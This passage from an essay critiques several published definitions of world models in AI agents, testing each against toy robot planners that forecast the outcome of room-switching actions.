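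Their test of the second condition changes one action in a plan and measures how much the forecast changes. This is a good way to catch a model that ignores actions, and they report that most benchmarks neglect it. But the change in the forecast needs to be compared with the change in the true probability. If a robot in room A plans to switch ten times and someone replaces the first action with "stay", its true chance of ending in room B changes by less than 0.001. The sound planner's forecast would correctly change just as little, so the test would make it look insensitive to actions. If the plan is instead to switch once and then stay, the same replacement lowers the misinformed planner's forecast from 0.4 to 0. The forecast moves in the right direction, but it should have started at 0.7.

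Chu and colleagues separate whether something is a world model from whether anything uses it, so a weather simulator can count as one even if nothing plans with it. This is sensible for software that people build on purpose, but it leaves open when an agent *has* a model. They also describe how much error is allowed only in words such as "usable" and "meaningful".

Their third level adds the ability to learn, which the candidate above lacks. If "switch" worked 70 times in 100, an evolver that had started with an estimate of 0.4 would find out why its forecasts were wrong, keep the correction and check that it caused no new errors. Altair likewise expects agents to learn their models from limited data and computing time. But the sound planner would still contain a model if an engineer had typed in the 0.7 and the planner could never change it. Learning therefore seems to belong in an account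 of how agents get models and keep them accurate, and a definition of containing a model can leave it out.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. Requiring compression is a promising way to exclude the table robot, because one number is enough to describe "switch" in both rooms, while no physical memory could hold the table. It doesn't exclude every shortcut, because a robot could answer all the ten-attempt questions correctly with a rule as short as "switch if k is below 7".

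The laboratory's definition is otherwise very demanding. It covers only the physical world, and the accompanying text requires a world model to handle every kind of sensory data, so none of the planners could meet it. The same paper later gives a looser rule, under which a system counts as a world model only if it maintains an internal representation of state, models how that state changes, and makes testable predictions. All three planners meet this rule, including the misinformed one, because its predictions are testable even though they are wrong. The rule requires a model to cover the effects of actions only "where relevant", so it could admit passive forecasters that Xing and colleagues would exclude.

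The paper emphasizes what a model represents more than the other two do. It argues that understanding the present situation and its causes should come first, with prediction as a way to test and refine that understanding. It also objects to sorting world models by their output, because one internal model could produce images, predicted states or proposed actions, depending on the request. This is a good reason to define a model by its internal variables, but the paper doesn't specify how to identify those variables or how accurate they must be.

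None of the three definitions includes a map for reading a model out of an agent or a limit on the resources that map may use. The definitions were mostly written for systems in which an engineer built or trained the model as a recognisable component, so there is little to extract. They also work well for the three planners because we know where each planner stores its number. To apply them to a network that learned only from rewards, we would first have to find out whether any part of it serves as a model.
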